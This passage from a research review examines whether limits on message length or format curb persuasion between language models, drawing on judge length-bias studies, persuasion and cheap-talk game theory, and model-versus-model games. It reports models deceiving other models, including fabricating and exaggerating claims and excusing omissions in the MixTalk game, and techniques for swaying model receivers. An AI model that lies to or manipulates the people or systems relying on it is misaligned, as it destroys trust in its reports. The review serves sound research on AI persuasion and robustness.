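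The picture experiment supports the finding about stated conclusions, at least for some models. One of the four styles of persuasive text insisted on the wrong answer in a sentence or two, with no reasons. It cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 26.4%, while an argument built to sound logical left it at 79.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern (62.3% and 90.7%). Most of the smaller, downloadable models were swayed more by the logical-sounding argument. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, kept 81.8% accuracy against bare insistence but only 42.6% against the logical-sounding argument. Limiting a persuader to a sentence or two would therefore protect some receivers much better than others.

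### Talkative players in a game of deception

A result from a game also seems to count against the view that length itself sways models. In *Among Them* (2025), Idziejczak and colleagues had eight models from 2024 play 640 games in which four crewmates try to complete tasks and identify one impostor, who tries to eliminate them. The players discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to remove. Players that produced more tokens won slightly less often (correlation −0.070, p = 0.012).

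The correlation accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in who won, and it is weak evidence of how receivers respond to long messages. The token count covers a player's whole output, including planning that other players never saw. Longer games also produce more tokens. As impostor, GPT-4o often spent its turns pretending to do tasks, so many of its games ran to the round limit, when the crewmates win. That would link high output to losing even if message length had no effect on the other players. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the second-highest output and won the most games. At most, the result shows that writing more does not guarantee influence when several players compete for it over many turns.

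### Length bias in newer models

Most of the evidence on recent models comes from a different task, in which a model compares two answers to the same question. Companies and researchers use this method to grade other models. The answers are not written to the judge or in reply to each other, so these studies are only indirect evidence about persuasion, but they include models released in 2026.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter, from −1 to 1. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-down version of a complete one, so the longer one should win. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88%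 to 100% of these pairs, but they differed on the padded pairs.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, took a broader sample. They ran 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a standard set of 2,391 comparisons between real answers. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for every one of them, and they conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern. Their sample includes all five of Soumik's judges, which makes it possible to set the two measures side by side:

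| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The same model can show a strong preference for padding on one measure and almost no length bias on the other. This may be because length works mainly as a tie-breaker. The answers in each of Soumik's pairs differ only in padding, so even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. Real answers also differ in accuracy and usefulness, which may outweigh that preference. A judge that rewards useful detail and penalizes filler could also have a correlation near zero. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that a judge ignores padding. They are surprising, because judges that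 recognize complete answers should show some preference for length wherever better answers tend to be longer. Soumik's negative scores call for caution, since −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of only six, which could be chance.

The most recent test, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), found the opposite bias, against padded answers. It had five judges from 2026 (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and the Haiku and Sonnet versions of Claude 5.5) compare 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. Earlier tests had padded only the worse answer, so a judge that disliked padding would have looked accurate. This test also padded the better answer, and all five judges then turned against it often enough to meet the study's threshold for bias,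 at least 5 changed verdicts in 100 beyond chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, favored padded answers.

Part of this may be good judgment, since padding can make an answer less clear, and the two answers differed partly in clarity. Either way, if these judges respond to arguments as they do to answers, filler would hurt a persuader's case, and a word limit that forced the persuader to cut it could make the case more convincing.

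The same study has some evidence for the tie-breaker explanation. It also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Across most of the irrelevant cues tested, the models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. If length behaves like those other cues, it will matter most to a receiver that is already unsure. That would fit the padding experiment, in which a small model answered examination questions.

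None of these judge studies repeats the substitution test on a current model, so the strong evidence that length itself persuades comes from one pair of small models from 2025, tested on multiple-choice questions with a single message. The judge studies make it doubtful that the strongest current models would respond to padding the same way.

### Protecting the receiver instead of limiting the persuader

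If length misleads a receiver, an alternative to capping messages is to make the receiver less sensitive to length. Asking it to disregard length does not seem enough. Every judge in the October 2026 test had instructions to ignore length, but the newest models still marked padded answers down. Soumik tried several ways of reducing judges' biases, such as scoring against a fixed list of criteria or reasoning step by step, but none reduced length bias across all the models.

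Zhao and colleagues tested a more demanding prompt, in which they asked the receiver to find any misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why those statements should not count, and then decide from the facts and its own knowledge. With Llama 3 8B as the persuader on factual questions, the prompt lowered the persuasion rate and raised the share of receivers that kept the correct answer.

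The gain may have come from something other than checking the argument. The usual prompt allowed only a single letter in reply, while the new one let the receiver write out its reasoning first. For models without built-in reasoning, adding "Let's think step by step" alone had reduced persuasion slightly. The advocated answer was also always wrong, so a receiver that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can suppress useful changes of mind. They did not test the prompt on padded messages, so its effect on length bias is unknown.

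In their tests of reasoning models, switching on the receiver's reasoning lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its finished message, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its working. Reasoning thus protected receivers more against the longer messages, which a length limit would shorten. A limit may therefore add less protection when the receiver already reasons before it answers.

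## The view that a few fixed signals can influence as much as free text

The first two views hold that a word limit weakens a persuader by removing either claims or length. A third view comes from game theory, where a persuader can often achieve as much with a handful of fixed messages, such as "recommend" and "do not recommend," as with any amount of prose. If real receivers behaved like those in the theory, making a persuader choose from a short list would barely reduce its influence, and banning free text would be a poor defense. The mathematics is settled, but it assumes that receivers reason far more carefully about a persuader's motives than people or language models may do.

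### One signal for each action

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Before learning the facts, the persuader chooses a rule that gives the probability of sending each signal in each possible situation. The receiver knows the rule, and the persuader can't depart from it later. The rational receiver revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and then takes the action that is best for it.

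Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts. The courtroom judge is an ordinary receiver who hears only the prosecutor. In the version used in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the initial probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge values correct convictions and correct acquittals equally, and therefore convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor reveals nothing, and convicts 30% of defendants if the prosecutor reveals everything.

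The prosecutor can do better by reporting "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this rule, so on hearing "guilty" the judge's belief becomes

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{"guilty"}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

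This is just enough to convict, and the conviction rate rises to 60%. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as by acquitting everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits from the communication.

A richer language couldn't raise the conviction rate any further. Cheng and You (2025) explain in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that a rational receiver's beliefs, averaged over all the possible signals, must equal its starting belief. If the judge convicts in a share $q$ of cases, with a belief of at least 0.5 in each, the average belief is at least $0.5q$. That average must equal the starting belief of 0.3, so $q$ can't exceed 0.6.

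Similar reasoning shows why two signals are enough. Suppose the prosecutor wrote long reports that left the judge 55% sure of guilt in some cases and 80% sure in others, and the judge would convict in both. If the prosecutor replaced all these reports with the single word "convict," the judge's belief would lie between 55% and 80%, and the judge would still convict. A persuader can merge any messages that lead to the same action, so it never needs more signals than the receiver has actions.

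How many signals are enough therefore depends on the decision. Two are enough for a vote between two candidates. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of £1, so they had 101 possible actions if they gave whole pence. A persuader limited to two messages might well have less influence there.

### Persuasion without commitment

The prosecutor's scheme works only if the prosecutor is bound to a rule that the judge can see, and few persuaders can bind themselves in this way. Without that commitment, the prosecutor would say "guilty" in all 70 innocent cases instead of 30, because it prefers a conviction even when the defendant is innocent. The judge would then learn nothing from the word and would acquit everyone, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't change that.

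Economists call communication cheap talk when it costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides' interests partly agree. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, restate the model. The persuader sees a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a number $a$, and the payoffs are

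$$U_{\text{receiver}} = -(a - \omega)^2, \qquad U_{\text{persuader}} = -(a - \omega - b)^2$$

The receiver wants to choose the true value, and the persuader wants the receiver to choose a value that is higher by the bias $b$. For example, a financial adviser might know what share of a client's savings should go into a fund but want the share to be 4 percentage points higher, so $b = 0.04$.

Exact figures can't stay credible in this situation. If the client believed them, the adviser would say 0.44 when the truth was 0.40. The client would learn to subtract 0.04, the adviser would respond by adding 0.08, and so on. Rough messages can be credible because they don't allow small exaggerations. An adviser who can say only "low" or "high" will often tell the truth, since a false "high" would push the client further than the adviser wants.

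Credible messages therefore divide the range into intervals. At each boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the messages on either side, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$. For $N$ intervals that together cover the range from 0 to 1, the lengths are

$$\ell_{j+1} = \ell_j + 4b, \qquad \ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

With $b = 0.04$ and $N = 4$, the first interval has a length of (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and the others have lengths of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The client responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval:

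| Message | True value | Client's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 0.51 to 1 | 0.755 |

When the true value is 0.51, for instance, the adviser wants the client to choose 0.55. That is halfway between 0.345 and 0.755, so the adviser has no reason to prefer either message.

A fifth interval is impossible, because the first would need a length of (1 − 1.6)/5, which is negative. At this bias, then, at most four distinct messages can carry information. Even if the adviser wrote a thousand words, a rational client would sort them into one of four groups. The maximum is seven messages at a bias of 0.01 and two at 0.12. From 0.25 upward, nothing the adviser says carries information. These are upper limits, since outcomes with fewer messages are also possible in theory, including one in which the client ignores the adviser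 completely.

### Where free text could still help

In both models, a message affects the receiver only through what the receiver infers from the persuader's choice to send it. Free text could add something only if receivers don't reason this way, for example if they take claims at face value, forget what the persuader wants, or respond to tone and length, as the small model in the padding experiment did. Text can also do things the two models rule out, such as raising a consideration the receiver had never thought of or making a claim the receiver can check.

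The evidence on people suggests that such departures are large. In the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, the AI was much less persuasive when it argued for the same side without evidence and reasons. A receiver that cared only about which side the AI was on would have responded equally either way. Some models come closer to the theory's prediction that a bare signal is enough. In the experiment with photographs, GPT-4o gave in to unsupported insistence, but it was hardly a rational receiver, since it gave up correct answers.

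### How model advisers use their freedom

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as the adviser in the cheap-talk game, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. Each model received the true value, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short free-text message. The researchers collected 39,569 messages across five levels of bias and several prompts. They left Llama 3.3 70B out of the pooled results because 16% of its messages did not follow the required format.

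To measure how much the messages revealed, they divided the range of values into 20 equal parts and used a scale from 0, for no information, to 1, for messages that always identify the right part. Under the three basic prompts, the models revealed far more than the theory allows:

| Bias | Most messages that can carry information | Information in theory | Information the models sent |
|---|---|---|---|
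| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they reported were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructions to maximize their own payoff produced almost the same results as instructions that stressed honesty.

After the researchers told the models how many intervals the theoretical solution had, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models did so in at most 0.5%. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the stronger models have the strategic ability but don't use it unless asked.

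Whether stating the value plus the bias is a poor strategy depends on the receiver. The receiver in this study was a statistical program that learned which true values went with each model's messages, so in effect it subtracted the bias. At a bias of 0.04, the adviser's average squared error was about 0.0016 and the receiver's was close to zero. With the four credible intervals, the adviser's error would be about 0.0148 and the receiver's about 0.0132, so both would be worse off. A receiver that took the stated number as the true value would choose exactly what the adviser wanted.

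Limiting these advisers to four fixed messages would therefore leave them worse off with either kind of receiver, which counts against the view. However, they would lose precision rather than eloquence, since nearly all their messages under the basic prompts were bare numbers, even though they were free to write prose.

### Words, numbers and dummy text in games

Three experiments from 2026 compare restricted or meaningless messages with ordinary sentences more directly, but they do not measure persuasion. Pairs of models play simple games and exchange messages before they choose their moves. Neither player has a position to argue for, and the experiments measure how often the models cooperate or how steadily they play. Both can change without a change in belief, because a player may cooperate without believing anything its partner wrote, and its choices may become steadier just because its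 prompt contains more text.

The first experiment, by Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate but both do better if both cooperate. Four small models played ten rounds at a time, 100 times in each of six settings, such as business or international relations. Before each round, the players exchanged one sentence, one word or nothing. The researchers measured how far average cooperation in each round strayed from a smooth curve, so a lower figure means steadier play. The table gives the number of settings, out of six, in which messages made play significantly steadier:

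| Model | One sentence | One word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 13 |

One word worked in almost as many settings as a sentence for every model except Falcon. The size of the effect is harder to compare because each kind of message had its own no-message group, and those groups differed. In the neutral setting, a sentence cut Qwen's unsteadiness from 0.37 to 0.06, while one word cut it only from 0.43 to 0.27. For Granite, one word did at least as well as a sentence: one word cut unsteadiness from 0.20 to 0.005, and a sentence cut it from 0.19 to 0.04.

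Single words did worse in networks of 50 players, where each player sent one message to all its neighbors. Across 12 combinations of model and network type, one-word messages made play significantly less steady in three and steadier in two. One-sentence messages made it steadier in four and less steady in none. Lorè and Heydari suggest that sending no message may be better than sending one word in such systems, though they had only ten runs for each comparison.

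*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), a follow-up with the same four models, covered four games with incentives that ranged from conflict to full agreement. Players switched moves from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with one-sentence messages. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and increased it in five.

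To find out whether the content of the messages mattered, the researchers took games that had already been played with messages and kept the record of earlier moves fixed. They then replaced the latest message and calculated, from the probabilities the model gave to each move, how likely it was to switch. The figures are reductions in expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points:

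| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

When both texts were presented as the partner's words, real messages did better than unrelated text in all four models, by 21 points in Qwen and by 5 to 10 in the others. This is a fairer test of content than a comparison with plain unrelated text, because it changes only what the partner seems to have written. Plain unrelated text gave Qwen more than half of the benefit of a real message, worked about as well as one for Falcon, and did better for Granite. This resembles the padding result, in which meaningless text made a message more persuasive.

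The test covers only the immediate effect of a single message. In complete games, messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points, though its partner's latest message had almost no effect. The reduction must have come from something else, such as earlier messages or the model's own words. A message's effect also depended on what the partner had just done. For Gemma, the effects of self-interested and cooperative messages differed by 11.9 points if the partner had just cooperated, and by 24.3 points in the opposite direction if it had not.

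*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of numbers with language. GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 played 26,880 games of the same four types, each lasting one round or ten. The prompts gave each player a cooperative or a selfish personality. In some games the players wrote to each other in English, and in others they could send only ten numbers of up to three digits, with no agreed meaning. In further games, players received either random numbers from a computer program or nothing.

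The results differed widely between models. Numbers had the same effect as English in one case, but in others English had an effect that numbers did not. In a single game of Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays only if both players choose it, GPT-4o pairs with one selfish player cooperated 52% of the time without messages. Messages in English and messages made of numbers both reduced this to 35%. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma between selfish players, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 53% of the time with numbers and 2% with English. In the last of ten rounds, selfish DeepSeek-V3 players cooperated 96% of the time with numbers of any kind, including random ones, and 18% with English. DeepSeek-V3 tended to cooperate by default, and only language reliably changed that.

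Part of the difference may come from the instructions. Players who wrote English messages were told to be convincing and to treat the scenario as real, while players who sent numbers were given neither instruction. The comparison would have been fairer if both groups had been given the same goal.

The experiment shows that receivers respond to bare numbers. For each combination of model, game and personalities, Buscemi and colleagues tested whether a player's move depended on the numbers it had received. In single games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 cases, compared with none of 53 when the numbers came from the computer program. The link was about as common (23 of 57) when the researchers had asked the sending model for random numbers without mentioning communication, so the players had not necessarily invented a code.

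Many of the numbers were payoffs from the game. In Snowdrift, each player would like the other to clear a road. In GPT-4o's most common exchange, a cooperative player repeated 3, the reward if both helped, and a selfish player repeated 5, the reward for leaving the work to the other. Such a signal is easy to read, but it did not always predict the sender's move. In 18 games of Stag Hunt with identical messages, the cooperative player cooperated in nine and refused in nine.

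### Bayesian persuasion in ordinary language

Li and colleagues came closest to testing the view directly. They had language models play three standard examples from the theory: the prosecutor, police announcing their patrols, and a professor writing recommendation letters. In the professor example, a third of the students are strong, and the employer gains as much from hiring a strong student as it loses from hiring a weak one. The professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which gets two thirds of all students hired.

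In the restricted version, another model scored how strongly each letter supported the student, and a program rounded the score to yes or no. In the free version, the employer's model read the letter itself. In both, the researchers improved the professor's strategy by repeatedly revising the professor's writing instructions, for example on tone. Over 20 runs, free text performed roughly as well as the two fixed signals, and if anything slightly worse. In both versions, the messages described strong students, guilty defendants and patrolled roads accurately.

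The theory predicts this result, but the design favored it. The receiver's prompt included the main parts of the persuader's rule, and a rational receiver that knows the rule has no use for additional wording. The method also kept only the ten most successful writing instructions, so it may have missed more persuasive letters. Finally, the comparison measured how often the persuader lied or told the truth, which shows whether it found the best strategy but does not directly measure how far it changed the receiver's belief.

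Other evidence suggests that model receivers are less guarded than the theory assumes. Cheng and You had seven models argue for claims taken from online debates and similar sources. The receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1, the most successful persuader, moved that opinion by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved the opinion of Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.71 points and that of Mistral 7B by 1.48 points.

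The larger figures are hard to reconcile with rational receivers. If a receiver's starting beliefs are right on average and its rating rises evenly with its belief, a persuader can gain only by pushing the belief over the next threshold on the scale, and the average gain is less than one point. Mistral moved further than that after one message, so it probably took the arguments largely at face value. The experiment did not test a recommendation without arguments, so it is unclear whether Mistral needed them at all.

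He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, studied what wording adds when the receiver doesn't know the persuader's rule beforehand. Their persuader describes the rule in the message. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller would lie if the car were bad. Nothing holds the seller to this statement, so in theory it is also cheap talk, and a cautious buyer should give it no weight.

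The researchers wrote the messages in two styles, one with explicit calculations and one in everyday language, and compared them with a simple appeal and with a stronger message built on classical rhetoric. Five models acted as receivers. The table shows how often they accepted the proposal, in percent, with two of the persuaders:

| Message | DeepSeek-V3.1, stakes given as numbers | DeepSeek-V3.1, stakes not given | GPT-5, stakes given as numbers | GPT-5, stakes not given |
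|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with calculations | 98 | 87 | 98 | 93 |
| Rule in everyday language | 83 | 96 | 86 | 96 |
| Simple appeal | 58 | 84 | 63 | 83 |
| Rhetoric | 56 | 86 | 61 | 77 |

Receivers often acted on the unenforceable promise, and the wording changed how often they did. Calculations worked best when the prompts gave the stakes as numbers, and everyday language worked best when the models had to infer the stakes from the story. All four messages were free text, so the figures don't show how a fixed signal would have compared. In a separate blind comparison, 25 AI researchers preferred the messages that described a rule in 63% of cases, and liked the everyday version best. However, they were judging the messages, not deciding on the proposals themselves.

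The calculations were persuasive partly because they looked authoritative. Receivers noticed errors, but calculations that had no bearing on the decision worked almost as well as correct ones. Among receivers that knew about Bayesian persuasion, acceptance was 80% with correct calculations, 75% with irrelevant ones, and 56% with incorrect ones.

He and colleagues also varied how much the receiver stood to lose from accepting a bad offer. When they tripled the loss, acceptance fell from 96% to 31% for messages with calculations, as it should for a receiver that weighs the risk. For messages in everyday language, it fell only from 58% to 50%. The researchers attribute this to strong updating of beliefs, but a simpler explanation may be that the risk is easier to overlook when a message never puts a figure on it. A persuader limited to "accept" or "reject" could not play down the risk this way.

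## The view that what matters is whether claims can be checked

In a cheap-talk game, few messages are credible because the persuader faces no penalty for lying. Messages can be more credible if the receiver can look up the persuader's claims, because lies may be exposed and a persuader with good facts can prove them. According to the fourth view, whether claims can be checked matters more than a message's length or form, and limits on length or format matter mainly because they make claims easier or harder to check.

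### Why a persuader may be unable to hide bad news

In the extreme case, a disclosure game, the persuader can stay silent, but the receiver can verify anything it does reveal. Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), showed that the persuader may then be unable to hide anything by staying silent. Economists call this argument unraveling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains it using firms that have news for investors. The firm with the best news discloses it, so investors infer that a silent firm has something worse. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on.

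Suppose used cars have inspection grades from 0 to 4, in equal numbers, and each grade adds $1,000 to a car's value. Every seller has a certificate that it can show or hide but can't forge, and buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth. If all the sellers hid their certificates, buyers would pay $2,000, the value of an average car. Sellers with better cars would do better by showing the certificate, which lowers the average among the rest:

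| Grades without a visible certificate | Price of a car without one | Sellers who gain by showing theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | $2,000 | Grades 3 and 4 |
| 0, 1, 2 | $1,000 | Grade 2 |
| 0, 1 | $500 | Grade 1 |
| 0 | $0 | None |

Buyers end up knowing the grade of every car, although no rule required sellers to disclose it. This depends on buyers asking why a seller is silent. A buyer who kept paying $2,000 for cars without a certificate would overpay for the worst ones.

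It also depends on prices adjusting to small changes in belief. Suppose the buyer can only accept or refuse a car at a fixed price of $1,500. An average car is worth more, so the buyer may accept without seeing a certificate, and then no seller has a reason to show one. A persuader can therefore keep much of its influence over a yes-or-no decision even if the receiver could verify every claim.

### How silence can stay ambiguous

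Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has any such information.

In the car example, suppose 50 sellers out of 100 have no certificate and can't prove it, while the other 50 have ten cars of each grade. Sellers with grades 0 and 1 can now hide among those with no certificate. Buyers pay for a car without a certificate

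$$\frac{50 \times 2 + 10 \times 0 + 10 \times 1}{70} \times \$1{,}000 \approx \$1{,}571$$

A seller with grade 2 still gains by showing the certificate, but one with grade 1 does not. Grade 0 cars sell for $1,571 instead of nothing, partly at the expense of sellers who have no certificate. Even if only 10 sellers in 100 had no certificate, grade 0 cars would sell for about $714. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* similarly argues that buyers would be wrong to suspect every silent seller, since some have no information to give.

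Disclosure costs have a similar effect. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith traces this to a 1983 model by Verrecchia. If showing a certificate cost $1,200, a seller with a $1,000 car would never pay to prove its grade, and buyers could no longer take silence to mean grade 0. Unreliable evidence also makes bad news easier to hide. If a database lookup often fails, the receiver can infer little from a missing record.

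### A game with partly checkable claims

Mahmud and colleagues' insurance game, MixTalk, lies between cheap talk and full disclosure. They also used the same rules for a job applicant facing a recruiter and a used-car seller facing a buyer. Each case had 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable. The receiver could make two to four checks when there were 12 attributes and three to eight when there were 24.

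For each size, the researchers combined the three stories with five sets of goals and costs. Five models played both roles: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Each pairing played 90 games. All five models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

The persuader sent structured claims, so the researchers did not have to extract them from prose. The persuader's instructions for the free-text statement were to give plausible reasons for anything it left out, such as privacy or a document that wasn't ready yet. In the car example, the seller might say that the certificate is in the mail.

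Both players knew each other's goals, the costs, and how the attributes tended to go together. In practice, the general payoffs took this form:

$$\text{persuader's score} = P - c\,\frac{\text{cost of claims}}{\text{maximum cost}}, \qquad \text{receiver's score} = (1 - E) - k\,\frac{\text{cost of checks}}{\text{maximum cost}}$$

$P$ measures persuasion from 0 to 1 as a weighted average over the attributes. Where the two sides' interests agree, an attribute counts as 1 if the receiver's estimate is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Where the persuader wants a high estimate, the attribute counts as the estimate divided by 4, the top of the scale. $E$ is the receiver's weighted error, also from 0 to 1, and $c$ and $k$ set the weight of the costs. With $k = 2$, as in these games, a receiver that had an error of 0.15 and spent a fifth of the maximum on checks would score 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45.

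A lie exposed by a fully reliable check reduced $P$ to 0. It also set $E$ to 0, which gave the receiver a perfect accuracy score however poor its other estimates were.

### Measuring lies and omissions

Mahmud and colleagues distinguish lies the receiver could have checked from lies it couldn't. Let $w_i$ be the importance of attribute $i$ to the persuader, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $D(m_i, \theta_i)$ be the distance between the claimed and the true value. Then

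$$\text{omission} = \sum_{i \text{ not claimed}} w_i$$

$$\text{fabrication} = \sum_{i \text{ claimed, checkable}} w_i\, D(m_i, \theta_i), \qquad \text{exaggeration} = \sum_{i \text{ claimed, uncheckable}} w_i\, D(m_i, \theta_i)$$

In an example with four equally important attributes, two of them checkable, a persuader leaves out one checkable attribute and claims 4 for the other, whose true value is 2. It claims 2 for an uncheckable attribute whose true value is 1, and tells the truth about the last. The distance between claimed and true values is measured as a share of the 0 to 4 scale. The persuader's omission score is 0.25, its fabrication score is 0.25 × 2/4 = 0.125, and its exaggeration score is 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.0625. A persuader that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to lie, so a low fabrication score can mean that it said little.

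Cogency is a rating from 0 to 5 of how convincingly the persuader justifies its message. Gemini 3 Flash rated all five models, including itself.

### What worked for the persuaders

The behavior columns in this table are for the games with 12 attributes:

| Persuader | Score, 12 attributes | Score, 24 attributes | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Cogency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 3.82 |
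| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 3.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 3.97 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.02 |

Kimi did best in the smaller games by fabricating and exaggerating freely. In the larger ones, receivers caught its lies more often and Grok overtook it. Mahmud and colleagues report that Grok fabricated about as much but was caught far less often, perhaps because it omitted information more selectively.

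Lying may have become riskier because a longer list of claims gives the receiver more chances to catch a lie, and a single exposed lie ruins the message. Suppose a persuader lies about a third of the checkable attributes, and the receiver checks half of the attributes at random with perfect reliability. With 6 checkable attributes, the persuader tells two lies and the receiver makes three checks, missing both lies 20% of the time. With 12, the persuader tells four lies and the receiver makes six checks, missing all four lies only 3% of the time.

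Lying doesn't appear to have helped much in any case. GPT-4.1 mini never lied, yet it scored only 0.06 below Kimi in the smaller games. The models differed in other ways too, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of lying.

Gemini left out about half of the relevant information in the smaller games and 77% in the larger ones. Mahmud and colleagues say that this lowered its score by making receivers more skeptical of its claims and more pessimistic about what it had omitted. Omission may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini left out just as much in the smaller games and scored higher. Gemini also fabricated heavily in the few claims it made and barely tried to justify them.

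Receivers were generally far less suspicious of silence than the theory of unraveling predicts. The researchers measured pessimism as how far below the expected average a receiver placed the omitted attributes. In the larger games, where persuaders left out half or more of what mattered to them, pessimism was between −0.02 and 0.00 for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. On average, these receivers inferred almost nothing from silence. This may be reasonable, because claims cost money and a persuader might have stayed silent to save it.

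### Good persuaders and poor receivers

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a persuader and skill as a receiver are largely opposites. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the ranking of the models nearly reverses between the two roles. But GPT-4.1 mini was weak in both, and five models are too few to establish a general rule.

The receivers' scores also need some interpretation:

| Receiver | Accuracy, 12 attributes | Cost of checks, 12 attributes | Score, 12 attributes | Score, 24 attributes |
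|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.02 |

All five models were almost equally accurate, and nearly all the difference in their scores came from the points they lost by checking claims. GPT-4.1 mini finished last in these games, although its estimates were about as accurate as those of GPT-5 mini, which finished first. Kimi was a poor receiver mainly because it lost too many points on checks, so its result is weak evidence about whether good persuaders are easy to fool.

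Distrust also led to mistakes. GPT-5 mini rejected true claims with a combined weight of 0.22, about twice Gemini's total, but it still did well overall because it spent little on checks.

### Changing what the receiver can check

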